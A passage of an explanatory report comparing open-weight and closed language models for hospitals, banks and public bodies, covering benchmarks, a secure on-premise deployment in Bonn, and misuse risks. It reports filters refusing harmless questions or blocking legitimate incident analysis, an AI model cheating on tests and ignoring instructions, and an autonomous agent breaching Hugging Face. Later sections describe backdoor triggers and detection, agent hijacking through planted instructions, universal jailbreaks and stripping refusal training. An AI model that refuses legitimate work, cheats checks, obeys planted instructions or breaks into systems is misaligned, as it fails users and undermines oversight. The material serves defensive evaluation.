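where B and A are two narrow tables. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain 131,072 numbers together, less than 1% as many. Training so few numbers takes far less memory than training the whole model. An institution can also keep several corrections for different tasks and load whichever it needs.

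Retrieval adds knowledge without changing the model. Software splits guidelines or other documents into passages, searches for those that match the user's question, and puts them into the prompt. When a guideline changes, the institution replaces the document instead of retraining the model.

*Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 medical studies of these methods. Fine-tuning worked best for narrow tasks with clear answers, and several studies needed only a few hundred good examples. Retrieval worked best when the documents were authoritative and closely matched the questions. In one study, access to a European guideline on heart attacks and related conditions raised ChatGPT-4o's accuracy from 71.1% to 92.1% and DeepSeek R1's from 78.9% to 94.7%. Access to the guideline affected accuracy more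 than the choice between the two models did.

Retrieval and fine-tuning can both make a model worse. Retrieval from poorly divided documents lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B by 7.1%. Dividing the text along its table of contents and combining keyword search with search by meaning produced a 6.1% gain instead. In a German emergency department, retrieval introduced formal errors into 23% of answers. In Lausanne, a version of Microsoft's Phi-4 fine-tuned for medicine invented content in 11 of 20 translations, compared with two for the original. The fine-tuning had apparently made it stop after about 1,000 tokens.

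Patel and colleagues rate 25 of the 35 studies at high risk of bias, often because nobody had tested the system outside the institution that built it. One stroke-recognition system was right in 99.0% of cases at its home institution but in 79.1% of cases in an outside group. A hospital that buys a fine-tuned model from another hospital should expect some loss of accuracy.

An institution can usually add retrieval to both open and closed models, so retrieval narrows the gap only when the documents help the open model more. Fine-tuning favors open models more clearly, because anyone with the weights can do it and the training data can stay on-premises.

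### Financial documents

A bank's analysts spend much of their time finding figures in long documents. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, asked 20 models 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports from around the world. The questions asked for facts such as a company's revenue or cash flow, and search software gave every model the same five passages for each one. When those passages contained the answer, Claude Opus 4.6 got 88.4% of questions right and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 got 83.5%, the third-best result. Kimi made up figures in 0.13% of cases, compared with 2.3% for GPT-5.2.

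The search failed on 575 questions, about 19%, and even the best models rarely answered those correctly. With those questions included, Claude Opus 4.6 would get about 74% right and Kimi K2.6 between 71% and 73%, judging by the ranges Spörer gives. People who answered the same kinds of question without time pressure got 82.8% right. A bank would gain more from better search than from a better model. If the search succeeded 90% of the time, Kimi K2.6 would get about 77% right, compared with about 74% for Claude Opus 4.6 using the original search.

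Claude models also graded the answers, which may have slightly favored Anthropic's models. Spörer used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade most models but the newer Opus 4.8 for Kimi and three other models, so small score differences between the two groups mean little.

Spörer also found that several Chinese models refused a few harmless questions, such as one about a company whose report quoted Xi Jinping. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions on Moonshot AI's own service but answered all of them on another company's service. This suggests that the refusals come from a filter on Moonshot's service rather than from the model. If so, a bank running its own copy wouldn't encounter them.

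The choice between open and closed models hardly matters for simpler work. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a sentence in financial news was positive or negative, and found no meaningful loss from using open models instead of Claude. Open models do worse on calculations. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), they scored substantially lower than closed models on corporate finance and often got less than half the questions right on topics such as capital structure. The strongest open model in that test was Qwen3-32B, which is much smaller than Kimi K2.6, so part of the gap comes from model size.

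### Legal work and public administration

Legal questions show how much retrieval can help an open model. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, gave 33 current models the facts of 500 cases that Thai courts had decided, and graded the verdict and reasoning from 0 to 10 using the rules for the Thai bar examination. The models answered once from memory and once with a tool for searching Thai statutes:

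| | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 7.40 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| With search | 7.78 | 6.39 | 1.39 |

The best closed model on Thai law was Claude Fable 5.1, and the best open model was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Search removed more than half of the gap between open and closed models because the open models had little knowledge of Thai law to begin with. The remaining gap is large enough to matter to a lawyer, and six of the 33 models did worse with search.

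The gap between open and closed models is smaller in some other countries. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, mainly on recalling legal facts. Closed models averaged 80.4% and open models 71.6%, but the best open models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-4.6, rivaled the closed ones. One plausible reason is that developers have much more text to train on in Spanish than in Thai.

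Reviewing a contract takes more than knowing the law. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes an open 27-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for Japanese law. Its developers added a separate LoRA adapter for contracts so that the model's performance on exam questions would stay the same. With the adapter, the model correctly implemented 83% of the listed terms when drafting contracts, though the test included only six contracts.

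The same model did badly at criticizing a clause that the other side had proposed. It found 24% of the risks and negotiating points on a checklist drawn from official commentary. No open model found more than 27%, while Claude Opus found 47.5%. Searching the statutes raised the fine-tuned model's result by less than one point. The developers think it would need to learn from reviews by experts or by a stronger model. (Claude Opus 5.5 did the grading here, which may have widened the gap a little.)

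*Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026), a study of open models for reviewing legal documents, cites work by Liu and colleagues in which closed models were generally better at finding particular clauses in contracts. Open models needed fine-tuning to match them, and quantization made the results worse. A law firm that quantizes a model to fit on one graphics card may therefore lose accuracy on this task.

Public bodies do a mix of this work. In a tax office, sorting letters is mostly labeling text, which a small model can do well. Answering them requires the law, often an old version of it, because a return from 2022 falls under the 2022 rules. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that open models lost 0.45 points out of 10 when they read the current text of a rule that had changed since the case, and an average of 0.79 points when the rule was no longer in the statute book. More than half of the court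 decisions they examined cited law that had later changed. A tax office can recover part of this loss by keeping every dated version of its rules in the search system, but only if the model uses the search.

### Detecting attacks

Hospitals, banks and public bodies have to monitor their networks for intruders, and the logs they search are sensitive. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open and seven closed models on 50 intrusion-detection tasks. In each task, an agent read reports about an attack, worked out which logs would show it, searched them, and wrote a rule to detect it in future.

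With enough time to finish, the best open and closed models scored about the same. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 Flash scored 0.74 out of 1, Kimi K3 0.72, xAI's closed Grok 4.6 0.71 and Claude Opus 5 0.69. The GLM run cost $2 and the Claude run $50 at list prices. A second complete run of GLM-5.3 Flash scored only 0.70, so the order at the top could easily change.

The benchmark normally stops an agent after 70 messages and gives it zero for the whole task, even if it had completed some of the steps. This understates some models' ability. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached the limit on 12 of the 50 tasks, and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62 without it. An institution that runs a slow but capable model locally can decide how long to let it work.

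Garg and colleagues also changed how they scored the individual steps, and this reversed the comparison on two of them. The original benchmark gave credit for testing if at least two of the agent's searches had returned something. The new score gave credit only if the agent had tested the rule it finally submitted. GPT-5.6 Terra passed the old check on 52% of tasks, because it made few searches, but passed the new one on all of them. The median scores for open and closed models changed as follows:

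| Step | Original score: open | Original score: closed | New score: open | New score: closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the attack techniques | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Test the searches | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Write the detection query | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

The new scores are closer to what a security team needs because they measure the finished work. To score the last step, the researchers ran each query and counted the attacks it caught, whereas the original benchmark checked only the results the agent pasted into its answer. By this measure, typical closed models are clearly better than open ones.

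Some of the 19 open models are very small, which pulls the median down, but a hospital can choose a better one. The best open and best closed models differed by at most 0.04 on each of the new scores. Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on one gaming graphics card at 4 bits, scored 0.66 on the detection query, compared with 0.71 for Claude Opus 5. The older gpt-oss-120b scored only 0.40, despite having more than four times as many parameters as Qwen3.8-27B.

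The same caution about comparing groups applies to code that institutions write with AI. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found that all the open model families it included had improved at writing secure code. Closed and open families still differed on only one type of weakness, the failure to check digital signatures properly. An earlier study, which included fewer open models, had concluded that GPT and Claude were improving while Llama was not.

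### What the results mean for today's models

Medical studies in particular tend to test models that are a generation old by publication. The Bonn study of scan requests came out in April 2026 and tested GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. Weng and colleagues published their results with GPT-5.3 Chat in October 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. Open and closed models have both improved since, so the scores are probably too low for current models, and the gaps may have widened or narrowed.

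An old result for a closed model can still be a useful target for open models. Kimi K2.6 has a higher ECI score than GPT-5, so a hospital that can run it might now get close to the 76% that GPT-5 achieved on scan requests. However, a higher overall score doesn't guarantee a similar result on this task.

The next table compares the best closed model with the best open-weight model on several tasks, using the odds of success as CAISI does. A ratio of 1 means the two perform equally, and a higher ratio means the closed model does better.

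| Task | Best closed | Best open-weight | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four choices about a scan | 76% | 41% | 4.6 |
| Finding risks in a contract clause | 47.5% | 27% | 2.4 |
| Picking a radiology diagnosis from a list | 88.9% | 84.1% | 1.5 |
| Answering questions about annual reports | 88.4% | 83.5% | 1.5 |
| Following cancer guidelines | 37.2% | 32.5% | 1.2 |
| Answering questions about eye diseases | 73.8% | 79.2% | 0.7 |

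Open models do best on tasks where the answer is in the text or on a list, and these tasks are good candidates for a local model. Open models do worst when they have to supply a judgment that the document doesn't contain, such as how urgent a scan is or what could go wrong with a clause. For these tasks, an institution should either get permission to use a closed model or leave the judgment to its staff. Cancer guidelines only partly fit this pattern. The overall gap is small, but open models did very badly when a patient belonged under a different set of rules.

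An institution can find out how open and closed models compare on its own work by testing a few on its own records, as Lausanne did, but it needs more cases than most of these studies used. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that is right 88% of the time and one that is right 83%, it would need nearly 800 cases per model, or somewhat fewer if both models answer the same cases.

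## Building and securing a local system

After choosing a model, an institution needs to set up a server, a network and user accounts, and its own officers have to approve the system before anyone enters a patient's record into it. University Hospital Bonn did all this in 2025. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß et al., 2026) describes the design, the approval and a trial week. The system is now a permanent service for more than 10,000 employees, who may use it on patient records without removing names.

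### From request to answer in Bonn

The system runs on a single server in the hospital's data centre, with eight NVIDIA A100 processors of 80 GB each. For the trial it ran DeepSeek-R1, quantized to fit. The programs run in containers, which are separate compartments that can reach only the networks staff connect them to. A request takes this path:

1. A radiologist opens a web page on the hospital's internal network. The browser connects to an entry proxy, a program that checks requests and passes them on. The proxy refuses connections from outside the hospital's network.
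2. The proxy forwards the request to the chat program, which manages accounts and conversations. This program is on an internal network that has no gateway, so it has no route to the internet.
3. The chat program sends the prompt to the inference server, vLLM, on the same internal network. vLLM runs the model and returns the answer along the same path.

Staff sign in with their ordinary hospital accounts, so the chat program has to check passwords against the hospital's central user directory. This requires an exception to the server's isolation. A separate proxy carries the queries, and the server's firewall lets the proxy reach only the directory's exact address. An attacker who took over the chat program could connect only to the directory machine.

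The firewall runs on the server, not in the containers. A monitor also checks whether forbidden outside traffic has become possible, perhaps because someone changed a setting during an update. If it has, the monitor shuts the containers down. This leaves staff without their chatbot, but that is a much smaller problem than a leak of patient data.

The design assumes that an attacker will get in somewhere. Nowak and colleagues list several possible routes, including malicious code in a model's files, in other downloaded software or in the chat page. Their main defence against malicious downloads is to give the code nowhere to send data, which works even if nobody notices the code.

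The system passed automated tests of its firewall rules, encryption settings and emergency shutdown, and the monitor detected no breach during the trial. But its developers also wrote the tests, which find only the weaknesses they thought of. An outside team trying to break in would be a harder test. The hospital has published its software, so other institutions can run such a test themselves or build their own copy, including a version for smaller models that runs on a single gaming graphics card.

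### Five approvals

The hospital needed agreement from five bodies, and most of them set conditions. The board of directors provided the money and the formal basis for running the system. The data protection officer wanted a written assessment of where data flows and what protects it, and limited chat storage to 30 days. The information security officer required a live audit and a separate document on the software, access controls and security measures.

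The works council, which represents employees in German workplaces, agreed on condition that the hospital would not collect usage statistics to monitor staff and that nobody would have to use the system. The compliance department classed the hospital under the EU AI Act as a deployer, which uses an AI system professionally, rather than a provider, which develops one or places it on the market. The hospital's duties were therefore mainly human oversight, training, and telling people when text comes from AI. Employees must complete a course on AI before they can sign in.

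These approvals apply only to the purpose the hospital defined, which is to help write radiology texts without making clinical decisions. If the hospital wanted the model to recommend treatments, it would have to repeat much of the approval process, and the rules for medical devices might also apply.

None of the five set a minimum accuracy for the model. They determined whether the hospital could process the data safely and left the doctors to judge the model's answers.

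### What users reported in Bonn and Magdeburg

During the week-long trial in July 2025, 22 radiologists, 17 of them still in training, could use ten ready-made prompts in their daily work whenever they thought one would help. Answers took a median of about three seconds to begin, and the server then produced about 25 tokens a second. The radiologists' median rating was 10 out of 10 for stability and 7 for speed.

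The server never handled more than two requests at once, even in the busiest hour, so the trial is weak evidence of how it would perform with thousands of employees. Nowak and colleagues suggest newer hardware or a smaller recent model such as gpt-oss-120b, which can fit on one processor and so avoids the slow connections between the server's eight processors.

Afterwards, the radiologists reported any critical errors they had seen, meaning fabrications, omissions or false statements that could have harmed a patient if left uncorrected.

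| Task | Radiologists who used it | Reported a critical error |
|---|---|---|
| Writing conclusions from findings | 16 | 3 |
| Correcting and improving reports | 18 | 2 |
| Suggesting diagnosis codes | 9 | 1 |
| Structuring CT reports | 5 | 1 |
| Correcting grammar and style | 13 | 0 |
| Recommendations from guidelines | 10 | 0 |
| Writing follow-up reports | 7 | 0 |
| Simplifying reports for patients | 7 | 0 |
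| Drafting emails | 5 | 0 |
| Translating | 2 | 0 |

Conclusions accounted for three of the seven reports of critical errors, more than any other task, and two of those three radiologists had seen several. This fits the results on other regulated work, where open models did best when the answer was already in the text. But the numbers are too small to rank the tasks. One user in five reported an error in structuring CT reports, a slightly higher share than for conclusions. Thirteen people saw no critical error when correcting grammar, but one user in five could still encounter one in a week. Only two people used a model for translation, which is very little evidence.

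The true number of errors may also be higher, because no independent experts checked the answers, and a radiologist who overlooked an omission couldn't report it.

A task may also not be worth automating even if the model is accurate enough. The radiologists saw great potential in automatic diagnosis codes, but said checking the model's suggestions took almost as long as looking up the codes.

Magdeburg's university hospital surveyed a broader group of staff about its own local system, which it launched in March 2025 on a server with one 80 GB processor. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, 2026) reports that 91 of the 322 registered users completed the survey two months after the launch. Forty of them (44%) said the system saved them at least 30 minutes a week. Twelve complained about false answers, such as invented references.

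Nobody timed the work, and 231 users didn't give complete answers. If none of those 231 saved half an hour, the share among all users would be 12%, and if all of them did, it would be 84%. Grünig suspects that early adopters were more likely to reply, which would make 44% too high. The form also had no answer for people who had lost time, for example by correcting the model's mistakes, so they would have had to tick the lowest choice, "0-15 min".

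Self-reports also can't show whether the resulting letters were better or worse, or whether a closed model would have saved more time. The survey does show that many employees found a fairly weak local model useful enough to return to, since 57 of the 91 used it at least once a week.

Grünig estimates that the system costs about €150 per million tokens, roughly ten times the price of a cloud service. That estimate does not include hardware maintenance, upgrades or security patches.

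### What the institution takes over from the developer

An institution with a local model has to filter requests, watch for misuse and maintain the servers itself, or pay someone to do so.

A local system probably needs less filtering than a public chatbot because its users are employees with named accounts. The more likely problems are a stolen password or a curious employee who enters the records of a patient they aren't treating. Detecting either requires a record of who did what, which is close to what Bonn's works council ruled out. A hospital could record sign-ins and unusual access for security without compiling statistics on how much each person uses the system, but it should agree with staff representatives on the difference before turning on the logs.

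Patching is less visible and never ends, because security holes turn up from time to time in the proxy, the chat program, the inference server, the container software and the operating system. Isolation reduces the danger by preventing attackers on the internet from reaching the server directly, but an attacker already inside the hospital's network may be able to reach it. Isolation also makes patching more laborious, because a server without internet access can't download its own updates. After every update, staff can repeat Bonn's automated tests to check whether the isolation still works. They should also repeat a sample of clinical tasks, because new server software can change a model's answers.

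Downloaded model files need checking before anyone opens them. Some formats can contain code as well as parameters, and Microsoft warns that simply loading a tampered model can run an attacker's code on the server. The first step is to scan the files for malware. An institution can also choose a format that stores only parameters, such as safetensors, and load new files first on a machine without patient data.

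An institution should also make sure that its model files come from the developer. In May 2026 a fake OpenAI repository that spread password-stealing software reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, according to CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026). Institutions with small servers have a particular problem because they need quantized models. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden behaviour in AI agents, notes that third parties quickly release quantized copies of new models and that many local users run them. Institutions can avoid these copies by using the developer's quantized version or by quantizing the original themselves.

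If a file's digital fingerprint matches the one the developer published, nobody changed the file in transit. A match doesn't show that the original was harmless, and the check fails if an attacker can replace both the file and the published fingerprint. This is why the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was so worrying. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that an autonomous AI agent got in through a malicious dataset, which ran code when the site processed it. The agent reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with public models. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI later announced its models were behind the breach.

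An institution may also be running an open-weight model without knowing it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on China, notes that companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. A bank that buys document software should ask the vendor which model the software uses and add that model to its records.

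Each new model needs its own tests, even if it comes from the same developer. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did well in one set of security tests described below, but its successor, GLM-5.3, repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security research firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Bonn's design makes it easier to change models because the network protections stay the same, but the hospital can learn little about a replacement from the error reports for DeepSeek-R1.

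Finally, the institution has to decide how long to keep the logs. Bonn's limit of 30 days suits a tool that helps a radiologist write a report, because the signed report stays in the patient's record. It wouldn't suit a tax office that may have to explain a decision three years later. That office could copy the exchanges that contributed to a decision into the taxpayer's file and delete the rest after a month.

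### Behaviour hidden in the weights

Malware scanners look for harmful programs, but someone who influences a model's training can also hide unwanted behaviour in its parameters. The model then works normally until the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Security researchers call this a backdoor or trojan.

Ordinary tests are poor at finding backdoors. *SilentCall*, which used the date as a trigger, found that benchmarks miss backdoors because benchmarks average over ordinary use. If one prompt in 10,000 happened to contain the trigger, a hospital that tried 1,000 prompts would have about a 10% chance of encountering it at least once, and an attacker can pick a much rarer trigger. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. The same limit on testing applies to models from any country, and to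 the many altered versions that strangers upload.

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, spent several years looking for better tests. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main methods. Weight analysis searches a model's parameters for statistical oddities. It is fast, but it works best on small models when clean models are available for comparison, and is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from the hidden behaviour to find an input that triggers it. It was arguably more successful, but it needs far more computing power, and a language model accepts too many possible inputs for a full search to be feasible.

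Reese and colleagues say that even when a backdoor is found, nobody can yet remove it and be certain that the model is clean. They also found that models can develop similar weaknesses by accident, for example by learning to associate cows with grass, so a suspicious result doesn't prove sabotage.

Two newer methods rely on models memorizing some of their training data. Microsoft released a scanner in February 2026 that prompts a model to reproduce parts of the data used to plant the backdoor. It then checks whether any phrase in that text draws an unusual share of the model's attention and makes its answers unusually predictable. The scanner doesn't have to find a trigger's exact wording, because incomplete versions often activate the backdoor too. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) instead fed each model's answer back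 to it as the next prompt, so that the text drifted towards what the model had learned in fine-tuning. This exposed backdoors in five of the six backdoored models, but also produced two false alarms.

Both methods are promising for small models. The largest model Microsoft tested had 14 billion parameters and Hasan and Hossain's largest had 15 billion, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion. Microsoft's scanner also works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and can miss other kinds of backdoor. A clean result is therefore mildly reassuring for a small specialized model but would mean very little for a leading open-weight model. The researchers planted the backdoors in these tests, so the results don't indicate how common backdoors are in the models that institutions download.

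Open weights do have one advantage here. Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, so a customer of a closed model can't use it and has to trust the developer.

Since testing can't rule out a backdoor, Reese and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, including checks on a model's origin, filters and continuous monitoring. Bonn's isolation is one such layer. It would stop a backdoored model from sending records to an attacker, but not from leaving a tumour out of a summary. Only a person or a second system that checks the summary against the original could catch that omission.

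### Agent hijacking

The system in Bonn only writes text in a chat window, but many institutions want agents that can also search records, update calendars and send emails. An attacker without access to the server can still hide instructions in an email or document that such an agent will read. If the agent follows them instead of its user's request, the attacker has hijacked it.

In July 2026, CAISI tested whether hijacking attacks could make an agent running GLM-5.2 perform four malicious tasks, using simulated emails, calendar entries and documents. It chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and situation, then measured how often that attack succeeded. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

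CAISI then used an automated system that repeatedly invented new attacks and adapted them to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the closed American models. This part covered only one malicious task and one delivery method, with five runs per model. CAISI concludes only that GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" than other open-weight models.

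CAISI tested the closed models with the extra protections that ordinary customers get, and the open-weight models without any, as an institution would first receive them. The comparison fairly reflects what each buyer starts with, but some of the closed models' lead may come from those protections. If so, a bank could narrow the gap by adding its own.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that agents based on DeepSeek R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those based on leading American models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models in the evaluation. In a simulation, its agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. Bonn used a model from the same R1 family, but in a chat program without tools for actions like these, an attacker can do much less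 harm. The evaluation covered the previous generation of models, and open-weight models have probably improved since then.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They hijacked every model at least once. Success rates varied sharply between models, and more capable models weren't always safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also tended to work on less resistant ones, but not the other way round.

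GLM-5.2's perfect result against known attacks is therefore less reassuring than its middling result against new ones. CAISI found the same pattern earlier in an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted older attacks well, but new attacks designed for it succeeded much more often. Open weights make such attacks easier to design because anyone can download the model and practise on a private copy. The developer of a closed model might notice thousands of failed attempts.

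An institution can't assume that another open-weight model would do as well as GLM-5.2. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focused on whether Kimi K3 could carry out attacks, not whether it could resist them. A bank that wants to build an agent on Kimi K3 should therefore run its own hijacking tests.

Nowak and colleagues expect their isolated network to suit agents, because a hijacked agent couldn't send anything to the internet and an agent working only with internal databases would read trusted data. The first point is sound, but the second is too optimistic. A hospital's databases are full of text from outside, such as referral letters and messages from patients. A hijacked agent could also do harm inside the network, for instance by changing a medication list. It would be safer to let an agent read records but not change them, and to have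 a staff member confirm each message before the agent sends it.

### Does local mean secure?

Synacktiv, a security company that built its own local system, argues that doing so gives it full accountability for data protection, makes the system auditable and avoids dependence on a third party. Nowak and colleagues caution that local hosting doesn't by itself protect patient data from software faults, wrong settings or compromised downloads. Both are right, because local hosting gives an institution control over its data but doesn't determine how well the institution protects it.

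A local model removes some risks completely, since an outside provider can't keep or disclose prompts it never receives. The prompts are mostly copies of records the hospital already stores, so a well-isolated local model with short-lived logs adds fairly little to what an attacker could steal by breaking into the main records system. An outside service puts another copy, at least briefly, on another organization's computers.

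A large provider's computers may be better protected than the hospital's. The provider can employ security staff around the clock, while a small hospital may have one technician with other duties. But a provider is a more attractive target, and even specialist companies can be breached, as Hugging Face was.

The response to that breach provides another argument for local models. Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack with leading closed models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. This kept the attacker's data and any stolen credentials inside its own systems. Hugging Face advises other organizations to test a capable local model before they need one.

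Hugging Face has the engineers to build and secure a local system, and Bonn has a research IT department that could build and test an isolated network. For institutions like these, a local model is probably the more secure choice for confidential text. A clinic with nobody responsible for installing security updates would be safer with a good contract and a provider that deletes its prompts.

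## What a smaller gap means for misuse

When a hospital runs an open-weight model on its own server, no outsider can read its prompts, and the developer can't change or withdraw the model. A criminal who downloads the same files gets the same benefits. As the gap between open and closed models shrinks, both get a more capable model.

### Why a download suits an attacker

If someone uses a closed model to plan an attack, the developer can filter the request, notice a pattern across many requests, close the account and improve the filter afterwards. The developer of an open model can do none of this when someone runs the model on their own server. The model is trained to refuse some requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove that training.

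The safeguards on closed models can fail too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's refusals on many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can block those prompts, whereas Z.ai can't fix a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2.

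The developer also can't take back copies that people have already downloaded. Z.ai's Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 showed 410,074 downloads in a month, though one user can download a model many times, and 37 quantized versions. If Z.ai deleted its own files, the other copies would still work.

Attackers face the same hardware limits as hospitals. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum memory needed to run the model at 217 GB, far more than a gaming graphics card has. This probably stops some amateurs, but an organised group can rent a server.

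It is hard to say how much open-weight models are already misused. Bengio and colleagues write that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyberattacks, based on security analyses by AI companies. Those companies can see how people use their closed models, but nobody has a similar view of downloaded ones. In one of the few public cases, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But an open-source agent is the software around a model, so the model itself could have been closed.

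### The lag as preparation time

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, treats the capability lag as time for defenders to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which it published in July 2026, says they can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

The clearest example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and made available only to selected defenders, through a program called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. It argues that GLM-5.3 has now brought comparable abilities to everyone. Z.ai released that model's weights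 in late August, so the defenders had a head start of between four and five months.

Defenders cannot spend that whole window finding flaws, because the fixes also have to be written and installed before it closes. Suppose the lag is six months. If defenders take two months to find a flaw and the software's maker takes one month to fix it, a hospital that updates its systems every three months may not install the fix until the last day. Most hospitals also had no access to Mythos Preview, so they could benefit from it only through their suppliers' updates.

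### What the British tests found

AISI gave models 70 narrow tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software or working out what a program does without its source code. A technical person with little security experience could do 18 of the tasks, while eight usually require an expert with more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

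GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

A longer test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 had, which puts it almost seven months behind. Combining these results, AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

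The upper end of that range slightly understates the lag for open models as a group. On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and wasn't at the frontier even then, so V4-Pro's lag on that test was more than seven months.

The open models were cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. These figures are based on the developers' list prices, and an attacker with a private server would pay a different amount. Still, a low price matters more to an attacker than to most users, because an attacker can tolerate many failed attempts.

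In a joint test in July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. A one-in-ten success rate would be too low for an office assistant, but a criminal who tried the same attack on a hundred badly protected networks might break into ten of them.

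### Why the estimates differ

Other estimates fall in or near the same range. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to Opus 4.6's, a lag of four months. Using 291 tasks, the security research group Lyptus Research put open models 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder. In October, Barry placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, a cybersecurity version of its index.

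GLM-5.3 is newer and stronger than GLM-5.2, but its lag is longer. One likely reason is that the frontier jumped in April. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in cybersecurity, and AISI matched GLM-5.2 with models from before that jump. AISI warned at the time that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump.

The choice of tests matters too. The Cyber ECI combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, meaning working attacks that take advantage of a flaw. Open models are much closer to closed ones at finding flaws, as Z.ai's own results suggest:

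| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (exploits built within six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 293 |

Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, produced these figures, but its ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are close to the government testers'. Cheating by the model could also have made the figures inaccurate. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular caught GLM-5.3 cheating in October. Z.ai removed some files and blocked most of the internet during its own tests to prevent this.

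All these tests leave out much of what happens in a real attack. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and their designers built in a path for the attacker to follow. A model that fails nine times out of ten would probably alert a bank's security team long before it succeeded, but a small clinic without such a team looks more like the simulation.

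The simulations also begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, so they don't measure how well a model writes phishing emails to steal passwords. A model much weaker than GLM-5.2 may be good enough for that.

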